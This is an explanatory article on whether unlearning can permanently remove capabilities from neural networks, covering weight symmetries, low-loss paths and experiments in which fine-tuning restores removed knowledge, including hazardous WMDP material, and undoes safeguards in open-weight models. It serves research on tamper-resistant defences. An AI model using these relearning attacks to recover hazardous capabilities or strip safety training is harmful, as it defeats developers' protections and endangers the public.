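# What loss-landscape symmetries imply for permanently removing capabilities from trained models

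## Capabilities, removal and the geometry of trained networks

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network does well on chosen data. Developers sometimes want to remove something from a trained model, either a capability or the influence of particular data, such as one person's records. A capability is a kind of task the model can perform, such as answering questions in one field, as measured by a stated test. Changing a trained model in this way is called unlearning. Demand for it comes from privacy law, copyright disputes and worries about misuse.

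Two facts about trained networks make it doubtful that a capability can be removed permanently. Countless sets of weights compute exactly the same function, and paths of low error often connect the solutions reached in separate training runs. A little more training might therefore always restore a removed behaviour. Whether this happens depends partly on where the weight settings with the behaviour lie relative to those without it, and on how fast training moves the network from one to the other.

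### Weights, loss and a network with two neurons

A network small enough to check by hand has most of the features that matter:

$$f(x) = a_1\,\mathrm{relu}(w_1 x) + a_2\,\mathrm{relu}(w_2 x)$$

The input $x$ is a single number, and relu returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. Each of the two terms is a neuron, with an incoming weight $w$ and an outgoing weight $a$. Suppose $w_1 = 1$, $a_1 = 2$, $w_2 = -1$ and $a_2 = 3$. For $x = 2$, the first neuron contributes $2 \times 2 = 4$ and the second contributes nothing, so $f(2) = 4$. For $x = -1$, only the second neuron is active, and $f(-1) = 3$. The first neuron responds only to positive inputs and the second only to negative ones, so correct answers on negative inputs can represent a capability that someone wants to remove.

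The loss measures how wrong the network is. Here it can be half the squared error, $\tfrac12 (f(x) - y)^2$, averaged over the examples, where $y$ is the right answer. With the data fixed, the loss depends only on the four weights, and the loss landscape is the loss as a function of those weights. It is a surface over a four-dimensional space for this network, and over a space with billions of dimensions for a language model. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and moves every weight a little way downhill, $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Fine-tuning repeats this process starting from an already trained model, usually on new data.

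Unlearning normally starts from a forget set, which holds the data whose influence should go, and a retain set, which holds the data on which performance must stay the same. In the small network, let the forget set be the single example $(-1, 3)$ and the retain set the single example $(2, 4)$. Setting $a_2 = 0$ then looks like a perfect removal, because $f(-1)$ drops to 0 and $f(2)$ is still 4.

Researchers usually can't trace a field of knowledge in a language model to a single neuron, so most methods remove it by further training. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, gives the common form of the training objective as $L_f + \lambda L_r$. The term $L_f$ rewards poor performance on the forget set, often by reversing the sign of the ordinary training loss, while $L_r$ penalises damage on the retain set and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The second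 term is included because reversed training on its own is very sensitive to its settings and can wreck the whole model.

Relearning is fine-tuning after removal that brings the capability back, whether or not it uses forget-set data. Relearning time is the number of updates a stated procedure takes to return the capability to a stated level. For example, fine-tuning the edited network on the forget example with a step size of 0.1 takes seven updates to bring $f(-1)$ above 2.5. The removal set the second neuron's outgoing weight, $a_2$, to zero but left $w_2$ at $-1$, so the neuron still responds to negative inputs, and the first update raises $a_2$ to 0.3.

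### Three things people mean by removal

A developer removing a capability may want to stop a particular output, produce a model that matches one never trained on the relevant data, or make the capability hard to relearn. Papers often don't distinguish these goals, but a method can achieve one and fail at the others.

Stopping an output is the least demanding aim. Ren and colleagues call methods with this aim suppression-intended. They restrict what the model outputs, though the model may still encode the information. Examples include training a model to reply that it does not know and adding a filter outside the model, which leaves the weights unchanged. Suppression may be all the developer needs when users can only send text to a hosted service, but even there it can let information through. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, cite studies in which a paraphrase or a question in another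 language was enough to draw out supposedly forgotten content.

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for the second aim. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the forget set and $R$ the rest of $D$. Training on $R$ yields a distribution over possible models because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Yoon and colleagues call unlearning exact if the edited model follows that same distribution. This is rarely attainable for large models, and the usual relaxation requires only that the two distributions, over either weights or behaviour, lie within some tolerance $\tau$ of each other. Both definitions use a model retrained from scratch on $R$ as the standard.

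This standard can require less removal than people expect. If the retained data contain the same facts in other words, a model retrained from scratch will still answer some questions about the forget set, so an edited model that refuses all of them does not meet the standard. The standard can also require much more removal than people expect. Yoon and colleagues describe a model that became better at mathematics because its developers used another company's reasoning traces without permission. Blocking the original problems would leave that improvement in place, while exact unlearning would remove the general skill to whatever extent the retrained model lacks it.

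Safety researchers use the word more widely, for capabilities as well as data, and usually leave out the comparison model. WMDP, a standard test, uses multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. A removal is considered successful if accuracy falls. Low accuracy is a reasonable goal, but it is compatible with all three aims and so can't distinguish between them.

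The third aim concerns cost, and the term for success at it is tamper resistance: how far a removal withstands someone who holds the weights and can change them. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, make this precise. An attack protocol $\mathcal{A}$ fixes which weights the attacker trains, with which optimiser, by what rule for the step size and with what random sampling. Starting from released weights $\theta$, the relearning time is

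$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; \mathcal{A}) = \min\{\,t : \mathbb{E}[L(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\,\},$$

the first update at which the expected loss on the attacker's data falls to a chosen level $\epsilon$. It is infinite if that never happens. A certificate is a proved lower bound on this time that holds for a stated class of models and attacks. Rosati and colleagues count only the training updates, so any preparation the attacker does beforehand needs a separate account.

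The two-neuron network shows that a model can match one retrained from scratch and still relearn a removed capability quickly. After setting $a_2 = 0$ suppressed the output, relearning took seven updates. Suppose instead that we train a fresh copy on positive inputs alone, with the second neuron starting at $w_2 = -0.1$ and $a_2 = 0.1$. That neuron outputs zero on every positive input, so its gradient is zero and its weights never change. The result is a true retrained-from-scratch model, with $f(-1) = 0.01$. The same fine-tuning raises $f(-1)$ above 2.5 in 13 updates, only six more than before. Even a perfectly unlearned model can therefore quickly relearn anything that a model without the capability could learn quickly.

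A more drastic edit sets both $w_2$ and $a_2$ to zero. The gradient for each of these weights contains the other as a factor, so plain gradient descent never moves either of them, and the relearning time is infinite. But anyone who has the weights can first set $w_2$ back to $-1$ by hand. This changes no outputs, because $a_2$ is still zero, and the relearning time returns to seven. These numbers don't carry over to real models, since they come from four weights and one example, but they show why a relearning time is hard to interpret unless the attack is specified.

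The work needed to restore a removed capability matters most for models whose weights are public. A company that hosts its own model can filter inputs and outputs, watch for abuse and withdraw the model if necessary. With open weights, it can do none of this. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) call arbitrary modification by later users the defining challenge for such models, and they quote the International AI Safety Report on the impossibility of recalling downloaded copies. Anyone with the weights can delete an external filter and train the model to stop refusing. Even exact unlearning only ensures that this person starts with a model equivalent to one never trained on the removed data. The developer can still influence how much further work it takes to restore the capability.

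Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, aimed to build safeguards that would survive hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. A year later, O'Brien and colleagues judged that attackers could consistently undo existing techniques within several hundred steps or fewer. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a few examples restored supposedly unlearned knowledge. They list resistance to relearning as a separate test from resistance to attacks that try to extract private training data. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight models, still describes tamper-resistant safeguards as early-stage and technically demanding.

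### One function, many sets of weights

A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the model's outputs the same on every input. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, write this as $f(g \cdot \theta, x) = f(\theta, x)$ for all $x$, where $g$ is the change and $\theta$ is the full set of weights. The original network and the one with $a_2 = 0$ agree on all positive inputs but differ on negative ones, so no symmetry connects them.

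The small network has two kinds of symmetry, and the table gives an example of each. The table's last row is the average of the first two.

| Setting | $w_1$ | $a_1$ | $w_2$ | $a_2$ | $f(2)$ | $f(-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Neurons swapped | −1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| First neuron rescaled by 4 | 4 | 0.5 | −1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Halfway between original and swapped | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

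Permutation symmetry means that reordering a layer's neurons, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the output, because the output is a sum and its terms can be added in any order. In the second row, the two neurons have swapped places.

Rescaling symmetry multiplies one set of weights by a factor and divides a matching set by the same factor. In the third row $w_1$ has gone from 1 to 4 and $a_1$ from 2 to 0.5. For any positive $c$, $\mathrm{relu}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{relu}(z)$, so

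$$\frac{a_1}{c}\,\mathrm{relu}(c\,w_1 x) = a_1\,\mathrm{relu}(w_1 x).$$

The factor has to be positive, because with $c = -1$ the first neuron would respond to negative inputs and ignore positive ones. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) used this symmetry to show that several popular measures of how flat the landscape is around a solution can change greatly while the function stays identical. Rescaling can also change how fast the same network trains.

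Two neurons have $2! = 2$ orderings, and a layer of 512 neurons has $512!$, about $10^{1166}$. Orderings in different layers are independent, so the total for a network is the product of the factorials of its layer widths (Crisostomi, 2026, *Model Merging*). *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives totals of $10^{3498}$ for three layers of 512 neurons and $10^{55109}$ for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. Its upper estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is $10^{82}$. Rescaling allows infinitely many settings, because each neuron in a relu layer has its own scaling factor, which can be any positive number. Rescaled copies form continuous surfaces in the landscape, while reordered copies are typically separate points.

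These figures alone are weak evidence about whether a capability can be permanently removed, because a network that lacks the capability has just as many symmetric copies as one that has it.

Spare neurons allow more weight changes that leave the network's output the same. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the symmetries of networks with one hidden layer, such as the two-neuron network. A neuron whose outgoing weight is zero can have any incoming weight. The attacker used this symmetry when resetting $w_2$ by hand. A neuron can also split into two copies whose outgoing weights add up to the original's.

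Language models have symmetries too, though not all the same ones. Their attention layers use the product of two sets of weights, the query weights and the key weights, to compute how strongly each position in a text draws on the others. In standard attention, the layer's output depends on these two sets only through their product. Zhao and colleagues explain that one can therefore transform the query weights by any invertible matrix and the key weights by a matching inverse without changing the output. The simplest case is multiplying one set by a positive number and dividing the other by the same number.

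### Paths between solutions

The last row of the table shows that although the original and swapped networks compute the same function perfectly, averaging their weights produces a network that outputs zero for every input.

The standard measure of this effect is the barrier, the rise in loss along a path above the level set by its endpoints. For the straight line between two models $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ of about equal loss, it is

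$$\max_{\lambda \in [0,1]} L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A + \lambda\theta_B\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(\theta_A) + L(\theta_B)\big).$$

On the two examples $(2, 4)$ and $(-1, 3)$, the endpoints have zero loss and the loss peaks at the midpoint, so the barrier is $\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 \cdot 4^2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 3^2\right) = 6.25$. The formula goes back to *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019), which applied it to classification error and treated a rise of less than two percentage points as no barrier. *BUMP* (2026) still uses it. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) subtracts an average of the endpoint losses whose weights depend on $\lambda$, which gives the same barrier when the endpoints have equal loss.

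Two models have linear connectivity when the barrier on the straight line between them is close to zero. Mode connectivity is weaker and requires only some path, usually curved, along which the loss stays low. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018) describes paths as simple as two straight segments joined at a bend.

The original and swapped networks lack even the weaker property. Any path between them takes $w_1$ from 1 to $-1$, so it must pass through $w_1 = 0$. At that point the first neuron contributes nothing and the second can respond to only one sign of input, so the loss is at least 2.25.

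One spare neuron is enough to let the two original neurons swap places along a bent path on which the loss stays at zero. The spare, third neuron starts with outgoing weight zero, so its incoming weight can move to 1 without changing the network's output. The outgoing weight of 2 can then shift gradually from the first neuron to the third. Both respond to inputs identically, so the output still doesn't change. The first neuron now has outgoing weight zero, so its incoming weight can move to $-1$, and the second neuron's outgoing weight can shift to it in the same way. Finally, the second neuron's incoming weight moves to 1 and the third's outgoing weight shifts to it, which completes the swap.

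A sparse trainable subnetwork is a small part of a network that can be trained alone to roughly match the whole network's performance. Researchers select one with a mask, a list of zeros and ones that switches most weights off and leaves the rest to train. The lottery ticket hypothesis, as Frankle and colleagues state it, is that randomly initialised networks already contain such subnetworks. This matters for removing capabilities because an edit might damage the part of a model that performs a task but leave another part able to learn it.

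### Four views

Researchers interpret these facts in four ways. Some think a trained network has many routes back to its old behaviour, and that at least one will take little effort whatever edits are made later. Others are more hopeful and think removal lasts if the weights move far enough from where the original training left them. A third group thinks developers must keep a capability out while building the model, because editing a finished one is too late. The most cautious think that nobody can promise permanence, and that a guarantee can cover only how much effort a specified attack would take.

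## The view that a trained network keeps many ways back

The case against lasting removal has five steps.

1. Very many settings of the weights compute the same function.
2. Low-loss paths connect the good settings that separate training runs find.
3. A large network contains many small subnetworks that could each learn a given task.
4. Unlearning changes a model's outputs but moves its weights only a little.
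5. Further training will therefore find a cheap way back to the removed capability.

This argument combines claims that different researchers make separately. Ainsworth and colleagues counted the reorderings behind step 1. Step 2 comes from research on mode connectivity, and step 3 extends the lottery ticket hypothesis of Frankle and colleagues from untrained networks to trained ones. Steps 4 and 5 come from unlearning research. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that current methods merely suppress a model's outputs. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) sketch in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* how small changes to the weights could have that effect.

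The steps reinforce one another. Relearning succeeds at any setting where the model performs the removed task well, not only at the original weights. Let $S$ be the set of all such settings, $\theta_0$ the original weights and $\theta_u$ the weights after unlearning. Because $\theta_0$ belongs to $S$,

$$\min_{\theta \in S} \lVert \theta_u - \theta \rVert \;\le\; \lVert \theta_u - \theta_0 \rVert .$$

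Symmetric copies of the original model add points to $S$, so they can shorten the way back but can't lengthen it. Low-loss paths join those points into larger regions, which should be easier to reach than isolated points. Spare subnetworks add solutions that don't rely on the part of the model the edit damaged.

In the two-neuron network, a symmetric copy of the original weights is closer to the edited weights than the original weights are. The second neuron had $w_2 = -1$ and $a_2 = 3$, and the edit set $a_2$ to zero, a move of length 3. Fine-tuning on the forget example settles at about $w_2 = -1.84$ and $a_2 = 1.63$, a rescaled copy of the original neuron that is only 1.83 from the edited weights.

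The argument depends mostly on step 4. If unlearning moves the weights only a little, the original weights are still nearby, and the argument doesn't need copies, paths or spare subnetworks. If unlearning moves the weights a long way, the argument needs all three to explain why training still recovers the capability. A short distance also doesn't guarantee a quick return. Setting both $w_2$ and $a_2$ to zero moves the small network by only 3.16 instead of 3, yet plain gradient descent could never undo that edit.

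### Recovery without the answers

Experiments on language models mostly test the conclusion (step 5). The simplest test is to fine-tune an unlearned model on the forget set and check whether the capability returns, but the model may just be learning the answers again. Hu and colleagues avoided this by fine-tuning on related text that didn't contain the answers to the test questions. They call recovery under these conditions benign relearning.

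One of their experiments used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. They used reversed training to make Phi-1.5, a small language model, forget 200 question–answer pairs about ten of these authors. They then chose one book by each author, fine-tuned the model on pairs that didn't mention those books, and tested whether it could name them. In a parallel experiment, they made Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter novels. They then fine-tuned it on relearning text that left out every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger", and tested whether it could produce the name again.

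In both experiments, more than 70% of attempts recovered the missing words after light unlearning. Recovery became harder as unlearning took the model further from its original state, as step 4 suggests it would. More relearning didn't always help. On the invented authors, success fell after about 40 updates.

Hu and colleagues also tested hazardous knowledge, using WMDP questions without the answer choices. A language model graded the free-form answers from 1 to 10. The original model, Zephyr-7B, averaged 5.92. Three removal methods lowered the average to between 1 and 1.67, and fine-tuning on general public text raised it again to between 5.08 and 5.2.

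The removal in those runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest alone. When reversed training changed all the weights, relearning still raised the score from 1.27 to 6.2. The researchers did find LoRA removals particularly easy to reverse, which is another sign that small edits give weak removals. The scores measure how relevant and useful an answer looks, so they don't show that the recovered answers were correct.

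Recovery can also depend on the test used. One removal method, RMU, trains a model so that its internal activations resemble random noise when it processes text it is meant to forget. After RMU, Hu and colleagues could easily restore the model's performance on multiple-choice questions but couldn't effectively restore its ability to complete sentences. Claims that a capability has returned therefore need to be checked as carefully as claims that it was removed.

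*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports similar findings from fine-tuning on small amounts of data that contain little information about the test answers.

### Hidden facts and removed facts

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) examines whether unlearning deletes a fact or only makes it harder to access. Deeb and Roger argue that relearning time alone can't settle this, because nobody knows how many updates a model without the fact would need to learn it.

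They define removal by asking what would have happened if the fact had been different. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the original model would have had slightly different weights. A method has removed the date only if the weights after unlearning would have been the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. Formally, the mutual information $I(U(\theta); Y)$ between the unlearned weights $U(\theta)$ and the answer $Y$ is zero, meaning that the weights contain no information about the answer.

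Nobody can compute that quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger used an indirect test. They collected facts that don't help predict one another, such as the years of unconnected events, and made the model unlearn all of them. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Retraining can't teach the model the remaining answers, but it can undo a general tendency not to give them.

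They removed facts from Llama 3 8B with three methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and reversed training combined with ordinary training on a retain set. The facts came from a list of twentieth-century events, from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and from a version of WMDP that they had filtered to reduce overlap between questions. Each run retrained on 628 facts and tested on 157 others. Their measure was

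$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}} .$$

Retraining the original model too corrects for any gain from practice with the question format.

When removal lowered accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% for facts learned in pretraining, the long first stage of a language model's training. Even when the researchers applied RMU so strongly that retained accuracy fell to 25%, retraining still restored much of the accuracy on the event dates.

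The exception was a set of made-up birthdays that the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning. Retraining recovered most of them after RMU, but after the other two methods the recovery rate, and therefore the accuracy, was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same retraining, so there was little sign that the removed birthdays were still there. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, but they tested only one dataset of this kind. Fine-tuned information isn't always hard to recover, since Hu and colleagues recovered names from novels that they had also taught by fine-tuning.

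Deeb and Roger checked that the test could detect well-hidden facts by building a model that they knew contained some. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of those birthdays by changing only the second half, so the information had to still be in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

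The test could wrongly suggest deletion because a model might hide each fact in a different place, in which case uncovering some facts would not help recover the others and the recovery rate would be low. The test also doesn't apply to skills, because they can't be divided into independent pieces. Someone who practises on one set of programming problems, for example, gets better at others. The 88% figure is therefore strong evidence about factual knowledge but only indirect evidence about the broader capabilities that developers may want to remove.

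### Removals that did not reverse

If step 5 holds without exception, no removal that leaves the model usable should resist relearning. Xu and colleagues looked for a counterexample. In their main experiments they sent a model up to 100 removal requests in a row and then fine-tuned it briefly, usually on the forget set. Fine-tuning on the forget set makes recovery easier than in the two earlier studies, because the model is trained on the removed material again.

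The forget set for their 6-billion-parameter model, Yi-6B, consisted of scientific abstracts and computer code. With reversed training at a step size of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 9.1%, and relearning raised it to 80.0%. At six times that step size, accuracy fell to zero and relearning raised it only to 2.1%. But the larger step size also destroyed performance on the retain set, where accuracy fell from 65.5% to zero and recovered only to 1.8%.

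Xu and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model of what unlearning does to a network's layers. For two layers that multiply their input by matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, suppose unlearning adds changes $E_1$ and $E_2$. The combined effect is

$$(W_2 + E_2)(W_1 + E_1) - W_2 W_1 = W_2 E_1 + E_2 W_1 + E_2 E_1 .$$

When the changes are small, the last term is negligible. A slight adjustment near the output can then ruin a model's answers while its earlier layers still process text much as before, and a little training can correct it. When the changes are large and occur throughout a deep network, the terms that contain several changes at once become important, and the damage spreads. This informal argument makes step 4 plausible but doesn't establish a bound on relearning time.

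The accompanying measurements are of the model's internal activations, not its weights. Xu and colleagues tracked how far the average activations moved along the two directions in which they vary most in the original model, averaged over layers. At the smaller step size, this distance was 11.5 after removal and 1.4 after relearning; at the larger step size, it was 133 after removal and 105 after relearning. Within this one model, the larger shift coincided with a failure to recover.

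The pattern doesn't hold across models. Qwen3-14B moved by 40.4 and still returned to 77.0% accuracy, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct, under a different removal method, moved by only 1.26 and recovered to at most 43.6%.

The choice of relearning data made a large difference. In further runs, after reversed training had brought Yi-6B's forget-set accuracy to zero, the researchers varied the fine-tuning data and its size relative to the forget set.

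| Amount of data | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Some of the recovery in the last column is probably the repair of a model that had stopped working in general, since reversed training at nearly the same step size had also cut retained accuracy to 6.2%. The column is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that almost any training restores a removed capability.

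The candidate for a lasting removal came from WAGLE, a method that changes only the weights with the most influence on the forget set. Xu and colleagues combined it with reversed training on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set. They restricted the relearning data to half of the retain set or to unrelated text.

On Yi-6B, forget-set accuracy fell from 78.9% to 37.8%, and fine-tuning on half of the retain set raised it only to 46.9%. In a run with stronger removal, forget-set accuracy fell to 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. Two other models gave similar results with unrelated text. Retained accuracy fell by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models were still usable.

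Xu and colleagues call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and the word "seemingly" is needed. They didn't retrain the models on any of the forget set in these runs, although a tenth of it had been enough to reverse the removals in their main experiments. The models also kept a good part of their accuracy on the forget set, so the removal was incomplete. The result counts against the broadest version of step 5, that any further training will bring a capability back, but it doesn't show that the removal would survive retraining on examples of what was removed.

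### How long relearning takes

The studies so far mostly report how much of a capability returned. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports how many updates it took for the capability to return. The definition of relearning time comes from a separate paper. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues compared ten existing defences as baselines for their own protective method.

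Nine of the ten defences edit a finished model. GradDiff balances reversed training on a forget set with ordinary training on a retain set. NPO penalises a model for assigning high probability to text in the forget set, and SimNPO and NPO-SAM are variants of it. RMU and RepNoise both push internal activations towards noise, and RepNoise and TAR aim specifically to resist later fine-tuning. ELM and RR are the other two editing methods. The tenth defence is a model whose developers filtered hazardous material out of its pretraining data.

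Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the biology part of WMDP and tested it on 255 held-out questions. They stopped a run when accuracy passed 60%, when the model broke down, or after 510 updates. The table gives the average number of updates over three runs for each step size. The last five column headings are step sizes in millionths. "Missed" means that all three runs reached 510 updates, and the figure after it is their average accuracy at that point.

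| Model | Accuracy at start | 1 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Llama-3.1-8B | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 |
| RR | 25.1% | 300* | 33 | 30 | 23 | 23 |
| RMU | 25.9% | missed, 55.8% | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | missed, 46.8% | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| SimNPO | 33.7% | missed, 49.9% | 63 | 43 | 40 | 30 |
| NPO | 28.2% | missed, 50.6% | 66 | 46 | 40 | 46 |
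| NPO-SAM | 27.5% | missed, 45.6% | 73 | 46 | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | 29.0% | missed, 30.7% | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | missed, 44.4% | 223* | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| Filtered pretraining data | 40.8% | – | – | – | missed, 47.6% | 126 |

*The average final accuracy was below 60%, so at least one of the three runs missed the threshold.

At the smallest step size, seven of the nine edits appear to hold. TAR looks best, with accuracy still at 30.7% after the full 510 updates. At every larger step size, all nine fail, except that at least one GradDiff run missed the threshold at 5 millionths. An attacker can choose the step size, so the relevant figure for each method is the lowest in its row. For the edited models, these figures range from 20 updates for ELM to 66 for TAR. Testing only the smallest step size would have led to the wrong conclusion about most of these methods.

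*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) had already found that the measured durability of TAR and RepNoise could change greatly with the random seed and small details of the fine-tuning.

The unmodified model needed 10 updates at its best setting, so the edits made relearning between two and about seven times slower. That ratio is rough because the counts seem to come from checks every ten updates, and an unmodified Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed 16 in another set of runs. The paper also names the starting model as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct beside the results but as Llama-3-8B-Instruct in its description of the experiment.

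The unmodified model started at 48.2%, so it also had to learn something to reach 60%. Because the fine-tuning questions came from the same test, each run combines recovering old knowledge with learning new material and getting used to the questions. The edited models may have reached 60% quickly partly because the task is easy to learn.

A better comparison would be a model retrained from scratch. The filtered model is the closest to that, and it took 126 updates, nearly twice as many as the slowest edited model at the same step size. This suggests that the edited models had kept something useful. But the comparison isn't clean, because the filtered model has a different base model, which doesn't learn effectively at the smaller step sizes.

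### Why the capabilities came back

These experiments support step 5 for the tested methods, at least when the relearning data resemble the removed material. They don't show that symmetries, connected solutions or spare subnetworks are the reason. No experiment changed how many paths or subnetworks a model had and then measured relearning. Rosati and colleagues' protective method rewrites a model without changing its function, but it uses this symmetry to make training harder and so hinder relearning.

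A more direct explanation is that recovery depends on how often the model saw the material before unlearning. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to memorise lists of common names containing the pair "Anthony Mark", then made it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. They then fine-tuned it on fragments that ended at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". If the pair had appeared seven times in each list, the model produced it in every test after 17 updates. With three appearances it did so in 23% of tests, and with one it never did.

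The original training had associated the two names more strongly in some cases than in others, while the network's architecture and symmetries stayed the same. Unlearning had made both names less likely without breaking the association between them, so raising the probability of one also raised the probability of the other.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes most benign relearning to shared sentence structure between the forget set and the relearning data, and finds only a limited role for shared topics. Making the structure of the forget set less uniform before unlearning, which does not change the network's symmetries, consistently suppressed the recovery.

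Deeb and Roger's results fit an equally simple explanation. If unlearning gives a model a single general tendency to withhold answers, then training it to give some of the answers will weaken that tendency for all of them. For this to happen, the facts must still be in the weights, but the network doesn't need a second way of storing them.

Symmetries also can't explain why some removals were reversed and others weren't. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, Yi-6B had the same number of reordered copies when relearning restored 80.0% accuracy as when it restored 2.1%. The successful runs don't seem to have reached a distant copy either. Their average activations returned almost to where they had been before unlearning, whereas reordering the outputs of whole layers would normally have left them far away. The measurement can't detect neurons reordered inside a layer, so it doesn't rule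 out every kind of copy. The simplest explanation is that relearning returned the model to somewhere near its original weights.

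## The view that removal lasts if the weights move far enough

If relearning mostly returns a model to somewhere near its original weights, a developer could try to move the weights so far that they don't return. On this view, most removals fail because they barely move the model. The idea is appealing in practice because a developer who has the weights from before and after removal can compute the distance between them in seconds, without running an attack or knowing where the network stores the capability.

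Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tested this view most directly in *From Dormant to Deleted*. They used small image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain from scratch, so they could compare every edited model with one retrained without the removed images, the standard for complete removal. Because they removed particular training images instead of a field of knowledge, they didn't have to decide which facts a properly unlearned model should still be able to infer.

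### Recovery without the forgotten images

The main experiments used ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The forget set was 500 of the 5,000 airplane images, and the other 49,500 images formed the retain set. A second version of the forget set drew the 500 images from all ten classes. A third used images of apples from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

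The result depends heavily on which airplanes are in the forget set. A classifier can usually recognise an ordinary airplane photograph it has never seen, because it has learned from thousands of similar ones. The model retrained from scratch labelled nearly all typical images correctly, and nearly all randomly chosen ones too, since most images are typical. High accuracy on such images after relearning is therefore not evidence that the removal failed. Siddiqui and colleagues instead used published typicality scores to choose the least typical airplanes. The original model had memorised these, while the retrained model labelled fewer than half of them correctly.

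They ran each unlearning method for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. They then fine-tuned each resulting model for ten epochs on the retain set, alone or with 10 or 100 of the forgotten images added. Finally, they measured accuracy on forgotten images not used in the fine-tuning.

SCRUB pushes a model's outputs away from the original's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set. Circuit Breakers does much the same with internal activations, and random relabelling trains on wrong labels. All three established methods brought accuracy on the forgotten airplanes down to around 50%, near the level of the retrained model. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone then raised it to nearly 100%, but the same fine-tuning did not change the retrained model's accuracy.

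That comparison rules out the possibility that the unlearned models inferred the labels from the retained images, because the retrained model was trained on those same images and could not do it. The language-model experiments had left that possibility open. Something specific to the forgotten airplanes must therefore have remained in the weights.

The contrast was sharper when the forgotten images came from all ten classes. Adding 100 of them to the relearning data didn't help the retrained model classify the others, since these odd images have little in common, but the unlearned models again climbed to nearly 100%. Recovery was somewhat weaker when the researchers replaced the retain set with test images the model had never seen, so the original training data seems to aid recovery more.

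A standard privacy check, which guesses whether a given image was in the training data, did not detect the problem. Its accuracy on the SCRUB model was 51.6%, close to the 50% expected by chance, although that model could recover almost everything. TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues designed to resist fine-tuning, added no resistance when Siddiqui and colleagues applied it after three other unlearning methods.

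### Distance and barriers as predictors

Some of the older methods did better than others, and Siddiqui and colleagues looked for a property of the weights that could explain why. Their first measurement was the straight-line distance between the original weights $\theta_0$ and the unlearned weights $\theta_u$,

$$\lVert \theta_u - \theta_0 \rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (\theta_{u,i} - \theta_{0,i})^2}.$$

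SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and random relabelling moved the model's weights only a little, while two methods that proved more resistant moved them further. These two methods fine-tune on the retain set with a penalty on large weights, which gradually shrinks any weight that the retained images don't need. Without the penalty, the same fine-tuning failed to remove the forget set at all.

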